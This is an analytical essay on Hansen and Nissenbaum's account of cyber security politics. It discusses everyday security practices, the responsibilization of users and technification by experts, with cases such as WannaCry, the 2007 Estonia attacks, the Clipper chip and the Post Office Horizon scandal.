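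A stolen card is weak evidence that banks could be looted. The theft shows that criminals sometimes get through, but not that they could empty many banks at once or that payments would stop across a country. The victim also usually sees the bank cancel the card and refund the money while other customers go on paying as before, which could just as well make the victim more sceptical about a collapse.

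On June 4 and 5, 2007, a server broke down at the Danish Medicines Agency, which routed all prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies, and 20,000 Danes did not receive their medication. Hansen and Nissenbaum use the case to show that even the few people without a computer at home or at work depend on computers. A patient who had never gone online could learn from the breakdown what a network failure means.

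The Danish case can only make a speaker more credible. Patients had no way to keep the server running, so the case gives no reason to ask for their cooperation. The server also broke down without being attacked, so anyone who cites the case to support measures against hackers is using an accident as evidence about attackers.

### Partner, liability and threat

Hansen and Nissenbaum find that cyber security campaigns treat the ordinary user as a partner in defence, as a liability, and sometimes as a threat. A single message can do all three. OnGuard Online, a website that the US Federal Trade Commission set up with the Department of Homeland Security, the National Consumers League and many other organisations, addressed readers as partners who would protect themselves once they understood the risks. Its page on file sharing warned that they might break copyright law, download a virus, "facilitate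 a security breach", or unwittingly download mislabelled pornography. A reader who facilitates a breach may expose other people too, so the page also treated readers as liabilities.

The Bush administration made this a general duty in its 2003 *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, writing that each American who depends on cyberspace "must secure the part that they own or for which they are responsible".

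Users become a threat when their computers are infected. Attackers can secretly install software on someone's machine and use it to send emails or to help overwhelm a website with traffic (a denial-of-service attack). The owner may notice nothing, and she harms strangers without intending to or suffering any immediate harm herself. *The Economist* reported in 2007 that FBI officials had suggested requiring computer owners to have something like a driving licence. Such a licence would treat all owners as potentially dangerous until they showed otherwise.

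Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that this kind of carelessness connects everyday life to national security. If a weak password only costs its owner money, it is a private misfortune, or at most a problem of consumer trust. It becomes a security matter when a speaker claims that attackers could use the owner's computer against a hospital or a government.

The vocabulary of "viruses" and "infected" computers supports the same connection. It implies a need for caution and carries over the idea from epidemics that irresponsible individuals endanger everyone's health. The metaphor is partly accurate, because some malicious software copies itself from machine to machine. But unlike a biological virus, malicious software has an author, and a company usually sold the product with the flaw that let it in. Advice about digital hygiene draws attention to the user and away from the author and the company.

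News coverage of the WannaCry attack in May 2017 shows how readily people assume that a user is to blame. WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Renaud, Flowerday and colleagues (2018) write in *Is the responsibilization of the cyber security risk reasonable and judicious?* that some early reports blamed a user who had fallen for a phishing message, a fake email that tricks people into clicking or giving away information. When that turned out to be wrong, journalists blamed Microsoft for not repairing an old version of Windows, and then Britain's National Health Service for not installing the repair Microsoft had in fact released. Later they blamed the British government, Western intelligence agencies and finally North Korea. Renaud and colleagues think several failures had to coincide for the attack to spread so far.

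Hansen and Nissenbaum worry that campaigns like OnGuard Online are hard to resist, because so many respectable organizations back them and the state and society appear to agree completely. This worry is reasonable for the licence proposal, which would restrict what people may do, but less convincing for a warning not to open strange attachments, which few people have any reason to resist.

### Firms as owners and as speakers

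A government that wants to protect computer networks needs the firms that own them. In the 2003 strategy, the Bush administration described the private sector as generally "best equipped and structured to respond to an evolving cyber threat" and said the federal government should not intrude into homes, small businesses, universities or local agencies to create secure networks. Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that this arrangement let the government share the financial and political burden and answer critics who feared for their privacy. Talk of national security also strengthened firms' demands for the protection of intellectual property and the prosecution of cyber crime.

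OnGuard Online's page on file sharing shows how these interests combine. Copyright infringement harms record companies and film studios, but it does not make a network less safe. The website listed it alongside viruses and security breaches, which gave users the impression that protecting the network and protecting the entertainment industry were parts of the same task.

Firms also warn their customers, and commercial interests shape these warnings. A company that sells antivirus software profits from worry. A bank wants its customers to be careful, but not so frightened that they go back to the branch. Hansen and Nissenbaum note that neither governments nor businesses want the public to become so afraid that it abandons digital technology. Warnings about everyday dangers therefore have to leave people willing to use the technology, a limit that doesn't apply to disaster scenarios such as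 a minister's vivid description of a national blackout. A bank's fraud warning, for example, has to end by telling customers how to carry on banking online.

Many employers go further and test their staff with simulated phishing emails, recording who reports them and who clicks. The same employee can count as a partner in security or a liability, depending on how she responds.

### Professional routines, vernacular security and responsibilization

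The sociologist Didier Bigo and the political scientist Jef Huysmans also study everyday practices in security, but they mean the routines of professionals, such as a border officer checking each passenger's name against a watch list. Hansen and Nissenbaum's concept concerns people like the passenger, for instance when posters urge her to report an unattended bag.

*Vernacular security* is how people in a particular place understand safety and danger. Hansen and Nissenbaum cite a 2005 article of that title, in which the anthropologist Niels Bubandt warns that the Copenhagen School's way of talking about threats is not universal. In *What Can a Critical Cybersecurity Do?* (Dwyer, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), a written conversation among six scholars, Lizzie Coles-Kemp similarly describes security as a "felt and lived experience", made up of many securities and insecurities that combine differently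 for each person. For example, a woman whose violent former husband knows her passwords may fear him far more than any foreign hacker.

Researchers of vernacular security would begin by asking that woman what she fears. A securitizing actor begins with a threat and looks for experiences that fit it, so the actor's speeches include card fraud but leave out her former husband. Coles-Kemp also objects to the common saying that humans are the "weakest link" in security. She argues that an industry has grown up to correct people's behaviour, and that describing them as inadequate adds to the inequalities of a digital society.

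*Responsibilization*, which means shifting a duty from the state to the citizen, comes closest to Hansen and Nissenbaum's concept. According to Renaud and colleagues, the citizen has to take precautions, and if she becomes a victim anyway, she has to accept some of the blame and all of the consequences. They contrast cyber crime with burglary and fire. Householders lock their doors, but the police also pursue burglars and the fire service puts out fires. For cyber security, they argue, most governments offer little beyond advice, much of it contradictory.

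They overstate the second part of their case. US federal law, for instance, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, so victims of the most familiar cyber crime bear almost none of the cost. The description fits better when someone loses family photographs to ransomware, because a refund can't restore them.

Responsibilization doesn't require any talk of national survival. Renaud and colleagues list unemployment and health among the problems that governments have come to treat as personal failures. A speaker can also use everyday experience to argue that the state should do more. Renaud and colleagues do this when they ask whether it is wise to rely on individuals if a few careless owners can harm many other people. The Bush administration had instead used the same premise to place a duty on each American. *Envisaging the role of Uncertainty in Acceptance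 of Cyber De-responsibilization* (Renaud, Flowerday and van der Schyff, 2021) proposes that it may be necessary to "de-responsibilize" citizens by giving them more support, though this would work only if citizens were willing to accept it.

### Civil defence and public health as precedents

Hansen and Nissenbaum acknowledge that everyday practices play a part in other fields of security, but they consider them particularly striking in cyber security. They contrast cyber security with the Cold War, when military warnings of nuclear war implied the end of everyday life. Cyber warnings concern dangers within everyday life, such as identity theft and email scams.

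Cold War civil defence doesn't fit this contrast. In the 1950s the US Federal Civil Defense Administration taught schoolchildren to "duck and cover", and its Grandma's Pantry campaign urged housewives to keep an emergency stock of food. In 1980 the British government's booklet *Protect and Survive* explained how to build a refuge at home from doors and bags of earth. Both governments presented nuclear war as something a prepared household might survive, and enlisted families in national defence.

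Governments had treated households as a security risk even earlier. From September 1939, people in Britain had to cover their windows at night so that no light would guide German bombers. Wardens patrolled the streets, and courts fined householders who broke the rules. One lit window could endanger a whole street, much as one infected computer can endanger a network.

Civil defence officials had less evidence to make their warnings credible. They could show pictures of Hiroshima, but no American family had experienced even a small nuclear attack, whereas millions have experienced a small computer crime.

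Public health campaigns match the cyber case more closely. Nearly everyone has had influenza, which makes a deadlier version easy to imagine. Health officials ask people to wash their hands and get vaccinated, and warn that going to work ill endangers others. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York in the early 1900s, carried typhoid without symptoms and infected dozens of people. Her position was much like that of someone who doesn't notice that their computer is infected. The authorities isolated her for about 26 years in total, a far harsher measure than requiring computer users to hold a licence.

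Hansen and Nissenbaum acknowledge the likeness to epidemics, which the vocabulary of viruses makes obvious. Their comparison with environmental campaigns is more convincing. Someone who collects frequent-flyer miles contributes to distant damage that everyone shares, whereas someone who downloads the wrong program may give a stranger access to her own bank account.

Other fields, then, also enlist households and give them these roles, but cyber security warnings depend more on everyday experience. Health officials can cite past pandemics, whereas people who warn of a cyber disaster have no founding incident to cite and so rely more on their listeners' own bad experiences.

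### Do warnings and experience change behaviour?

Several experiments test whether personal experience, or messages about personal danger, make people more cooperative. *The Microfoundations of State Cybersecurity* (Kostyuk and Wayne, 2021) starts from the view that breaches with national consequences most often begin with individual users' errors. Its survey experiment exposed people to different types of data breaches and examined the effects on their sense of risk and their online behaviour. Participants started with very little concern about cyber security and very little knowledge of safe practices. A personally relevant breach made people feel more at risk and more willing to behave safely, but their actual behaviour was harder to change.

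Meissner, Wilke and Puikytė (2025), in *Can young people be persuaded to adopt secure behavior in cyberspace?*, found an even wider gap between intention and behaviour. They randomly assigned 1,193 Germans aged 14 to 21 to read or watch Instagram-style messages. Some messages described only the danger of identity theft through social media. Others also offered reassurance about using a password manager as a remedy, for instance by saying that it works. A control group saw neutral material about digitalization. Participants then rated how strongly they intended to protect themselves, and the researchers recorded whether they clicked a link to a free password manager.

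The average intention was 5.63 on a seven-point scale and did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group. Only 60 people, or 5 percent, clicked on the link, again with no significant difference between messages. These results are evidence, though not conclusive, that a single message does little. Intentions were already so high that there was little room to raise them. With about ten clicks for each of the six kinds of message, only a large difference would have shown up. The link is also an awkward measure of caution, because people who have learned to distrust unexpected links may have avoided it.

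An experiment by Jensen, Durcikova and Wright (2021) had the opposite pattern. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing, summarizes it. The researchers gave 138 members of a university security training that described them as either highly or only slightly susceptible to attack, and followed them for 11 weeks. The stronger claims did not change what people said they intended to do or the precautions they took against password cracking. They did make people significantly better at avoiding phishing, which a survey of intentions alone would have missed.

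The researchers attribute the difference to how visible the threats are. Users see a phishing email, but they don't see a criminal using a computer to guess their passwords. If the researchers are right, appeals to experience should work worst for infected computers, because the owner may never notice the infection. Yet infected computers are the main reason for describing ordinary users as a threat to everyone else.

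Practice may reduce insecure behavior more than messages do. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* also describes a field experiment at a South African institution that sent simulated phishing emails to all 25,579 of its email users over two weeks. Insecure reactions fell by about 43 percent from the first week to the second. Because the exercise covered every user, there was no untreated group for comparison. Some of the fall may have occurred because colleagues warned one another or because the second week's emails were easier to recognize.

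Researchers also disagree about what a warning should contain. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (2025) recommends messages that stress how severe the threat is, but one study it discusses found that perceived severity did not predict how people behaved during a phishing attack. A sense of control looks more promising. In *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour*, a survey of 436 British and American students, those who felt more in control took more precautions. In the German experiment, too, participants had stronger intentions if they believed that the protection would work and that they could manage it. These are correlations, and people may feel in control because they already take precautions.

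### Does personal experience make disaster believable?

To test the credibility claim directly, researchers could remind randomly chosen participants of a fraud they had suffered, then ask all participants how likely a national cyber disaster is. Kostyuk and Wayne's finding that a personally relevant breach made people feel more at risk comes close to such evidence. But someone can worry more about her bank account without thinking the banks are more likely to fail together.

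Opinion research suggests that people often fear fraud without much fear for the nation, despite more than two decades of official efforts to connect the two worries. As part of a consumer-awareness campaign, Aspen Digital's *Take9* (2026) reports a survey in which 44 percent of respondents named crimes such as fraud and identity theft among their biggest worries about the internet. Only 25 percent named threats to national security, and 15 percent named the vulnerability of America's online infrastructure. Because more people worry about fraud, speakers have good reason to begin with it.

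Phishing, the most common experience, may also be the least frightening. In *Predicting Individual Differences to Cyber Attacks*, Pyke, Rovira and colleagues (2021) presented 142 American college students with hypothetical attacks and asked them to rate their feelings. Phishing provoked weaker emotions than ransomware or other malicious software. If phishing is less frightening, a speaker who wants to alarm people would do better to talk about ransomware, which fewer of them have experienced.

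Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, randomly assigned 1,022 Israelis to watch simulated television reports of lethal or nonlethal cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Exposure increased support for stringent cyber security regulation, which the researchers attribute to a heightened sense of threat. The study therefore bears on the purpose of making disaster believable, which is to win acceptance for new measures. It does not test whether personal experience contributes, because the reports did not involve the viewers' own accounts or computers.

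The kind of report viewers saw also affected which policies they favoured. Those who saw nonlethal attacks tended to favour more oversight, while those who saw lethal attacks tended to favour requiring the government to alert citizens about cyberattacks. That requirement places a new duty on the state rather than on its citizens.

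## Technification, or handing security to technical experts

People who fear a national cyberattack can't judge which defences would work, so they have to rely on someone who can. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe *technification* as a speech act, like securitization, in which someone presents an issue as one for technical experts alone and treats the experts' aims as politically neutral. If a minister says that the safety of the power grid is a matter for engineers and her listeners agree, her statement gives the engineers authority and leads everyone else to stop expecting a say.

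Relying on experts isn't in itself technification. A patient can let a surgeon decide where to cut and still decide for herself whether to have the operation. The surgeon would technify her choice if he operated without asking, on the grounds that everybody wants to be healthy and he knows how to make her so.

### The argument in steps

Hansen and Nissenbaum don't number their claims, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

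1. The threat is hypothetical, partly secret and hard to understand.
2. Technical experts therefore gain *epistemic authority*, which means that people believe them because they seem to know, even about things that have never happened.
3. People assume that the experts' technology serves neutral aims, such as a secure network.
4. Choices between competing aims therefore escape public debate.

There is good evidence for the starting point. The great cyber disaster hasn't happened, so there is no record of one to consult. Nissenbaum pointed out in 2005 that mastering computer security takes a daunting amount of knowledge, which most of the public lacks. New methods of attack continue to appear, and armed forces and companies keep much of what they know secret.

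It is less obvious that people respond by trusting experts. Nissenbaum also wrote that anyone who follows the debate learns that speakers may have strategic reasons to exaggerate or understate the damage, which is a reason to distrust all of them. Secrecy and complexity also favour different people, since an intelligence chief with classified reports may be unable to read code, and a professor of cryptography may have no access to the reports. Hansen and Nissenbaum give computer scientists the privileged role of speaking about the unknown, but officials with secret information can claim that role too.

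Technification keeps politics out of security decisions mainly by assuming that their aims are neutral. Nearly everyone wants computers to be secure, but somebody still has to decide whose computers to protect first and how much privacy to give up. The US National Security Agency, for example, reportedly knew for years about the Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack later exploited, and used it for espionage before telling Microsoft. Engineers' understanding of the flaw gave them no special authority to judge whether spying on foreign governments was worth leaving hospitals exposed.

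### When experts disagree, or ask politicians to decide

Schwarz (2016), in *The Securitization of Cyberspace through Technification*, applied the concept to American policy under Presidents Clinton and Bush. He argues that people rarely question technical experts because they see the experts as extensions of the technology, and therefore as unbiased. But his own survey of the literature describes a long public dispute over how dangerous cyberattacks are. Richard Clarke and Leon Panetta warned that they would be among the gravest dangers to the country. The political scientist Thomas Rid replied that such attacks were only more sophisticated forms of sabotage, espionage and subversion. Another scholar, Jon Lindsay, argued that few states had the resources to carry out a serious attack.

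Public disagreement of this kind undermines epistemic authority. Someone who hears both Clarke and Rid can't simply trust the experts, because she has to decide which of them to believe. But the public doesn't necessarily regain control. Two cryptographers who argue about which cipher a bank should use both assume that cryptographers should settle it. The quarrel Schwarz describes also involved former officials and political scientists more than programmers, so it was partly about who counts as an expert.

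Experts can also keep their authority but refuse to use it on political questions. Suppose cryptographers tell a parliament that they can build a messaging system that the police can read or one that outsiders can't read, but not one that meets both conditions. Even if everyone believes them, the choice is open to debate, because the cryptographers have denied that their technology serves an undisputed aim. But an expert who tells legislators to pass a particular bill at once, because the danger is too technical to discuss, is asking them to approve it without judging it for themselves.

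### The double move out of politics

Hansen and Nissenbaum conclude that cyber securitizations are so powerful because they involve a "double move out of the political realm". Speakers move the issue from the politicized to the securitized, and from the political to the technified.

Securitization moves an issue along the scale of politicization from open debate to emergency, while technification moves it the other way, back towards the matters that specialists regulate quietly. Both can happen at once because the danger can attract public attention even when specialists decide the content of the response. For example, a parliament might vote for a large cyber defence budget after an alarming speech, and an agency might then decide, with little outside attention, which traffic to monitor.

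Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that technical language can hide the political roots of a securitization. An open declaration of emergency draws attention to what the authorities do in the name of security, so opponents can criticize it, while a technical measure with the same purpose may go unnoticed.

Two cases from American encryption policy differ in how much public attention they drew. In 1993 the Clinton administration openly proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting the authorities unlock them. Civil liberties groups and companies objected, and the plan collapsed within a few years. In 2006 the government's standards institute approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption. Hardly anyone outside cryptography paid attention until 2013, when newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security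 Agency had apparently planted a weakness in it. The institute withdrew the method the following year.

Outside experts gave warnings in both cases. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, and two Microsoft cryptographers showed in 2007 how the random number generator could contain a back door. Experts can therefore use technical knowledge to expose a hidden policy as well as to conceal it. However, the 2007 warning had little effect for six years because so few people could understand it.

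### Why technification isn't desecuritization

Technification and desecuritization both remove the tone of emergency, but only desecuritization reopens debate. Suppose a government stops describing foreign telephone equipment as a threat to national survival. It could desecuritize the issue by asking parliament to weigh the equipment's price against the risk of espionage, which would return it to ordinary politics. It could instead technify the issue by sending the equipment to a laboratory for certification under criteria that nobody outside the laboratory discusses, which would give the public no more say than before.

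The Copenhagen School recommends desecuritization, so an analyst who only listens for talk of survival would count the laboratory as a success. Wæver's ideal, in which nobody thinks in terms of security, is especially hard to distinguish from successful technification. A practical test is whether people without technical training can still challenge the aim, and whether their challenge could change the result.

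Burton and Lain (2020) argue in *Desecuritising cybersecurity* that routinely leaving cyberattacks to military and intelligence agencies has led to excessive classification of threats and neglect of the wider harm to society. Less secrecy would weaken technification, since outsiders could check more of what experts claim. But Burton and Lain want to use the Copenhagen School's concept of societal security to emphasize the effects on society, including health, energy and transport. Their proposal might therefore replace one referent object with another and leave the issue securitized.

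### The expert and the hacker

The hacker is the computer scientist's disreputable counterpart, who has similar skills but uses them without permission. Nissenbaum argued in 2004 that Western politicians and media had come to see hackers as thieves, vandals and even terrorists, rather than as apolitical geeks who enjoyed breaking codes. Activists who hacked for political causes tried to reclaim the word. Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that both these activists and the officials who condemned them no longer saw hacking as an innocent game.

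In spring 2007, the Estonian authorities moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, and attackers then took down the websites of the parliament, the two largest banks and several news organizations. The head of Estonia's cyber defence committee described the attacks as "a kind of terrorism". Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that this language took politics out of the affair in two ways. The government's account in the international media omitted the possible grievances of Estonia's Russian minority, and computer experts were left to design the defences and trace the offenders. Attacking a bank's website can be a crime even if the attacker has a grievance, but calling it terrorism makes the grievance easier to ignore.

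Skill alone doesn't separate experts from hackers. In 1998 seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee, under their aliases, that they could shut down the internet in 30 minutes. The senators treated them as expert witnesses, and one member of the group, Peiter Zatko, later managed research programmes at DARPA. In *Enacting Expertise*, Shires (2018) found that professional cyber security conferences covered much the same material as hacker conferences, such as malicious software and stories of famous hacks. But the professionals wore formal dress and met in luxury hotels, while the hackers in an earlier study by the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman wore T-shirts and shorts and sometimes slept outdoors.

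### Disaster and utopia in the 2003 strategy

Officials who warn of a technical disaster often promise a technical solution. In its 2003 *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, the Bush administration described growing threats and looked forward to a time when using a computer might be "as dependable as turning on the lights or the water". Hansen and Nissenbaum object that computer scientists consistently emphasize that better engineering can't remove insecurity completely, because hardware fails, programs contain errors and complex systems behave unpredictably. They also object that many poor people can't depend on their lights or water.

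The comparison is also odd because the administration was measuring future computers against a power supply that it considered exposed to attack. Elsewhere in the strategy, it listed electrical transformers among the things that computer networks control.

Hope that technology will fully solve the problem supports technification because the only question left is how fast to develop it. If computers will soon be as reliable as tap water, connecting fewer power stations to the internet seems pointless. But Hansen and Nissenbaum slightly overstate the case when they find "exuberant faith" in the passage. The administration wrote that computers *may* become this dependable, and governments rarely fund research without a hope of this kind.

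### Interest rates, climate science and missile defence

Central banks show that technification can happen without an existential threat. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to meet an inflation target that the government chooses. Higher rates help savers, hurt borrowers and can put people out of work, yet much of the public regards the decision as technical. The technification is only partial, because an elected government can change the target and newspapers argue about the committee's choices.

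The committee's members also disagree in public. In August 2024 they voted five to four to cut the rate and published the split. The cut still took effect, because their power comes from a law and doesn't depend on convincing anyone. So disagreement can damage experts' epistemic authority without affecting their legal authority.

Climate scientists are in nearly the opposite position. They overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, but many people consider them political. Hansen and Nissenbaum connect this to repeated public disputes over environmental evidence, and to the expectation that ordinary people know something about the environment. The difference is in how audiences see the experts, and it could change. Hansen and Nissenbaum don't claim that computer security is itself more technical or less political than climate science.

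They cite no opinion surveys for this, and they leave out an obvious reason. Climate policy can raise fuel prices and close coal mines, so its opponents have a strong motive to look for faults in the science, while few people lose their livelihood because of a software update. The examples of central bankers and climate scientists suggest that agreement among experts may matter less than whether the public shares the aims it associates with them.

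Missile defence had everything technification seems to require. The threat was existential, much of the technology was secret, and few people could object to stopping a nuclear missile. In 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Hansen and Nissenbaum call the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative perhaps the most striking fusion of securitization and technological utopia.

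It nevertheless provoked a fierce debate. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel in 1985, arguing that nobody could trust software that couldn't be tested under realistic conditions. Thousands of academics pledged to refuse the programme's money. Critics also disputed the aim, since a country with a working shield might feel freer to strike first. The attempt to make missile defence a purely technical matter failed, but Congress kept funding the programme, though with less than Reagan requested.

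### Routine work and the Paris School

Much cyber security involves no dramatic threat and no speech. In *Cybersecurity between Hypersecuritization and Technological Routine*, Dunn Cavelty argues that the politics of the field runs along a continuum between the two poles in her title, and that where it falls depends on the context and the issue. Talk of cyber war is near the first pole and a weekly software update is near the second. She recommends combining Hansen and Nissenbaum's approach with others.

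On this continuum, an issue is not technified just because technicians handle it. If nobody has ever disputed how a company installs its updates, the matter was never political, so nobody has taken it out of politics. It can be hard to tell whether an issue was once political, because the argument that made it technical may have taken place decades earlier. Hansen and Nissenbaum mention that most writers date the securitization of digital technology to after the Cold War, although the historian Paul Edwards had shown that computing and Cold War defence were closely linked.

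The Paris School, a group of scholars around Didier Bigo, raises a more basic objection, that the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to speeches and too little to what security agencies do. In their view, a threat becomes established when agencies create units, collect data and spend money on it, and some of this happens before any minister mentions it. Dunn Cavelty likewise points to specialized bureaucrats, consultants and other experts "under the radar" who establish what counts as the truth about a threat.

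Treating technification as a speech act makes it hard to account for experts who work out of public view. Hansen and Nissenbaum emphasize computer scientists who address the public, whom they present as exceptions to the rule that security experts stay invisible. But a consultant who drafts a minister's list of risks may have more influence than a professor on television, and the public never gets to accept or reject the consultant's authority. On the other hand, if every agency routine helps to create security threats, it is hard to say when a debate closed or who closed it. Analysts probably need to study speeches to see how experts win authority, and routines to see how they use it.

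Dunn Cavelty (2018), in *Cybersecurity Research Meets Science and Technology Studies*, looked for politics in routine research. She examined publications on cyber security up to the end of 2016 in two large databases. Computer science was the biggest field, with 72 percent of the records in one database and 61 percent in the other. The ten most cited articles in each database all dealt with smart electricity grids or industrial control systems. These articles treated the technology as broken objects that engineers should fix for everyone's benefit, and said little about why the objects were broken.

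Dunn Cavelty argues that politics shaped this apparently unpolitical work. The number of publications rose steeply around 2012, when governments were paying more attention to sophisticated attacks such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. She admits she can only speculate about the cause, and engineers may instead have been responding to the spread of smart grids. Her evidence about vocabulary is stronger. The United States led by a wide margin in research labelled "cybersecurity", while China led in research labelled "information security", the term its government prefers.

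### How cyber experts are made

Shires studied how cyber security experts come to seem neutral. He attended seven conferences in Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Oman between October 2016 and November 2017, and listed the speakers at 165 such conferences in the region over ten years. Only 96 of the 1,177 speakers (8 percent) had spoken at more than three conferences and in more than one series, so a fairly small group appeared repeatedly as experts.

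All the conferences kept the lecture rooms apart from the area where companies rented sales booths. On stage, speakers said they weren't giving a sales pitch, even when they were discussing their own product and their slides carried a company's copyright notice. The same people then went back to their booths and openly promoted their products. Shires argues that the layout requires both performances, and he doesn't accuse the speakers of hypocrisy. He also argues that the separation sustains an ideal of pure expertise, without which the experts' claims to knowledge would be much weaker.

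This is direct evidence of how people maintain the appearance of neutral aims, but weaker evidence that anyone believes in them. Most delegates spent little time listening to the talks, and those in the audience mostly looked at their phones and laptops. Shires relied on his own observation and, as he acknowledges, didn't investigate how the experts saw their own performance. Events companies had also imposed the layout, which is standard at business conferences.

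Shires also questions the frequent complaint that the world has too few cyber security professionals. Experts help to define the risks, so as they bring more subjects into the field, the risks multiply and more experts are needed. Willers (2021), in a doctoral thesis, similarly argues that private firms help to produce the authoritative view of cyber risk, which limits the policies governments consider. Both arguments are compatible with the risks being real. For example, a hospital that connects its scanners to the internet has a new weakness regardless of who identifies it.

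Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, examined a method that experts use at work. She observed cyber security organizations in Norway, the United States and Britain from 2018 to 2020, and interviewed practitioners in these and other countries. Her subject is the Cyber Kill Chain, which the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2010. It divides an attack into seven stages:

| Stage | What the attacker does |
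|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target and looks for weak points |
| Weaponization | Prepares malicious software to fit a weakness |
| Delivery | Sends it, for instance as an email attachment |
| Exploitation | Uses the weakness to run the software |
| Installation | Establishes a lasting presence on the system |
| Command and control | Operates the system from a distance |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, destroys or encrypts data |

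Defenders try to interrupt the chain before the last stage, and they use the stage at which they find an intruder to guess what the intruder wants. According to Muller, the security community had earlier concentrated on repairing weaknesses, regardless of who might exploit them. Lockheed Martin's team borrowed the idea of a chain from American military targeting and compared its method to the army's planning against terrorists. The method directed analysts' attention to enemies and their intentions, and later models did the same.

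Looking for an intruder's next step is sensible if there is an intruder, and a method's military origin doesn't make it wrong. But analysts who use the chain start from a deliberate attacker. It has no stage for the faulty update that crashed millions of computers in July 2024, or for a violent former husband who already knows his victim's passwords. A tool that looks purely technical therefore contains some choices about which dangers deserve attention, even if no minister has announced them.

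### Why experts are needed, and what they miss

The most obvious objection to the concept is that societies need technical experts, for example to restore a hospital's files after a ransomware attack. Hansen and Nissenbaum would agree, since they ask security scholars to learn the main technical methods and computer scientists to learn more about politics. They object to experts having authority over aims. However, the line between giving technical advice and setting aims is not always clear, because experts also know which aims are achievable. When cryptographers report that no messaging system can give the police access while keeping everyone else out, they rule out an option that politicians would like.

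The proposed remedy is also incomplete, because a committee of computer scientists and political scientists would notice more of the political choices but would still be made up of experts. Dwyer and colleagues go further and ask whom cyber security is for. Dwyer suggests starting with people outside the West and asking how and why they are insecure before anyone offers them a technical solution.

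Lacy and Prince think technification is dangerous partly because it gives legitimacy to disaster scenarios. They also worry about what experts fail to see, which they connect with organized irresponsibility. They give the interference in the 2016 US presidential election as one example of a danger that earlier speculation had missed.

The election is a poor test of technification, because politicians and journalists had largely missed the danger too. A clearer case would be one in which outsiders reported a problem and officials dismissed them because they trusted the technology. This happened at the British Post Office, although no one claimed that the nation's survival was at stake. From 1999 its accounting system, Horizon, made by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in the accounts of many local branches. The people who ran the branches insisted that the software was at fault, but the Post Office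 maintained that it was reliable, and English courts presumed that computers worked correctly unless someone showed otherwise. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting before a judge ruled in 2019 that the software had contained serious errors.

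## How the three concepts work together, and whether they belong only to cyber security

Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that in cyber security, technification works together with hypersecuritization and everyday security practices, and they think this interplay gives the field its distinct character. But technification can evidently work alone, since the British Post Office defended its software for years without warning of a national disaster.

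### Five links

Hansen and Nissenbaum mention the connections at different points in their article. Put together, there are five:

| Link | What the speaker gains |
|---|---|
| Everyday experience supports the disaster scenario | A victim of card fraud finds it easier to believe that hackers could loot the banks |
| The disaster scenario supports demands on users | A careless click looks like a danger to the country rather than a private mistake |
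| Experts support the disaster scenario | People with technical authority confirm that the cascade could happen |
| Experts support demands on users | The same people tell the public which habits matter |
| The disaster scenario supports the experts | The stakes look too high to leave the matter to amateurs |

The second link partly depends on whether ordinary carelessness can cause harm on a large scale. It did in October 2016, when attackers used a huge number of hijacked internet-connected cameras and routers to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Many of the devices still had their factory passwords. Many people in the United States and Europe couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours, but the failure went no further than the websites. The manufacturers were also to blame, because they had sold devices with passwords that were easy to guess and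 sometimes impossible to change.

Alarming scenarios give experts a public audience, and the experts then make the scenarios more credible. This can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one, but it can mislead listeners about how much evidence there is. If a minister and a professor both warn of a national blackout, they sound like two independent sources, but the minister's warning adds little evidence if it came from the professor.

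Everyday security practices, which call on everybody to help, are compatible with technification, which leaves the matter to experts, because the experts decide what tasks users receive. A government can tell every household to install updates without asking any of them how much surveillance they would accept in return for safer networks.

### The attacks on Estonia in 2007

Hansen and Nissenbaum test their framework on the cyber attacks that followed the removal of a Soviet war memorial from central Tallinn. Many in Estonia's Russian minority saw the removal as a threat to their cultural and political status, while ethnic Estonians saw the memorial as a relic of Soviet occupation. During the street demonstrations, the authorities arrested 1,300 people, about 100 people were injured, and one died.

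The conflict then spread to the internet. Attackers flooded the websites of the president, parliament, several government agencies, banks and news media with traffic. They also published a fake apology in the prime minister's name and added a Hitler moustache to his photograph.

Estonia's defence minister called the attacks "a national security situation". Linnar Viik, a government IT consultant, said the attackers were trying to take the country back to the Stone Age, and called their target "part of our independence". Government and business had promoted the country as "E-stonia", a modern, digital country distinct from its Soviet past. Officials could therefore present a broken website as an attack on the nation's identity as well as on its computers.

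Everyday experience helped claims about the cyber attacks on Estonia reach people abroad. Estonians couldn't use online banking, contact the authorities or read the news online, and foreign readers could easily imagine losing the same services. Newspapers also quoted computer experts and reported that the attacks had come from about 50 countries and infected up to a quarter of the world's computers. Hansen and Nissenbaum say that reporters used such figures as proof of cascading effects. But even if the figures were accurate, they would show only how many computers had been hijacked and where they were, not that one failure had caused another.

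The warnings had some success. *The New York Times* called the events "the first real war in cyberspace", and NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon sent cyber security teams. Over the next year, NATO adopted a policy on cyber defence, created a Cyber Defence Management Authority and supported a new research and training centre in Tallinn. NATO had previously concentrated on its own encrypted communications, but now it also focused on its members' open networks.

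It is unclear how much of this the attacks caused. Estonia had proposed the centre in 2004, soon after joining NATO, and the alliance had approved the idea in 2006. The attacks may mainly have sped up existing plans.

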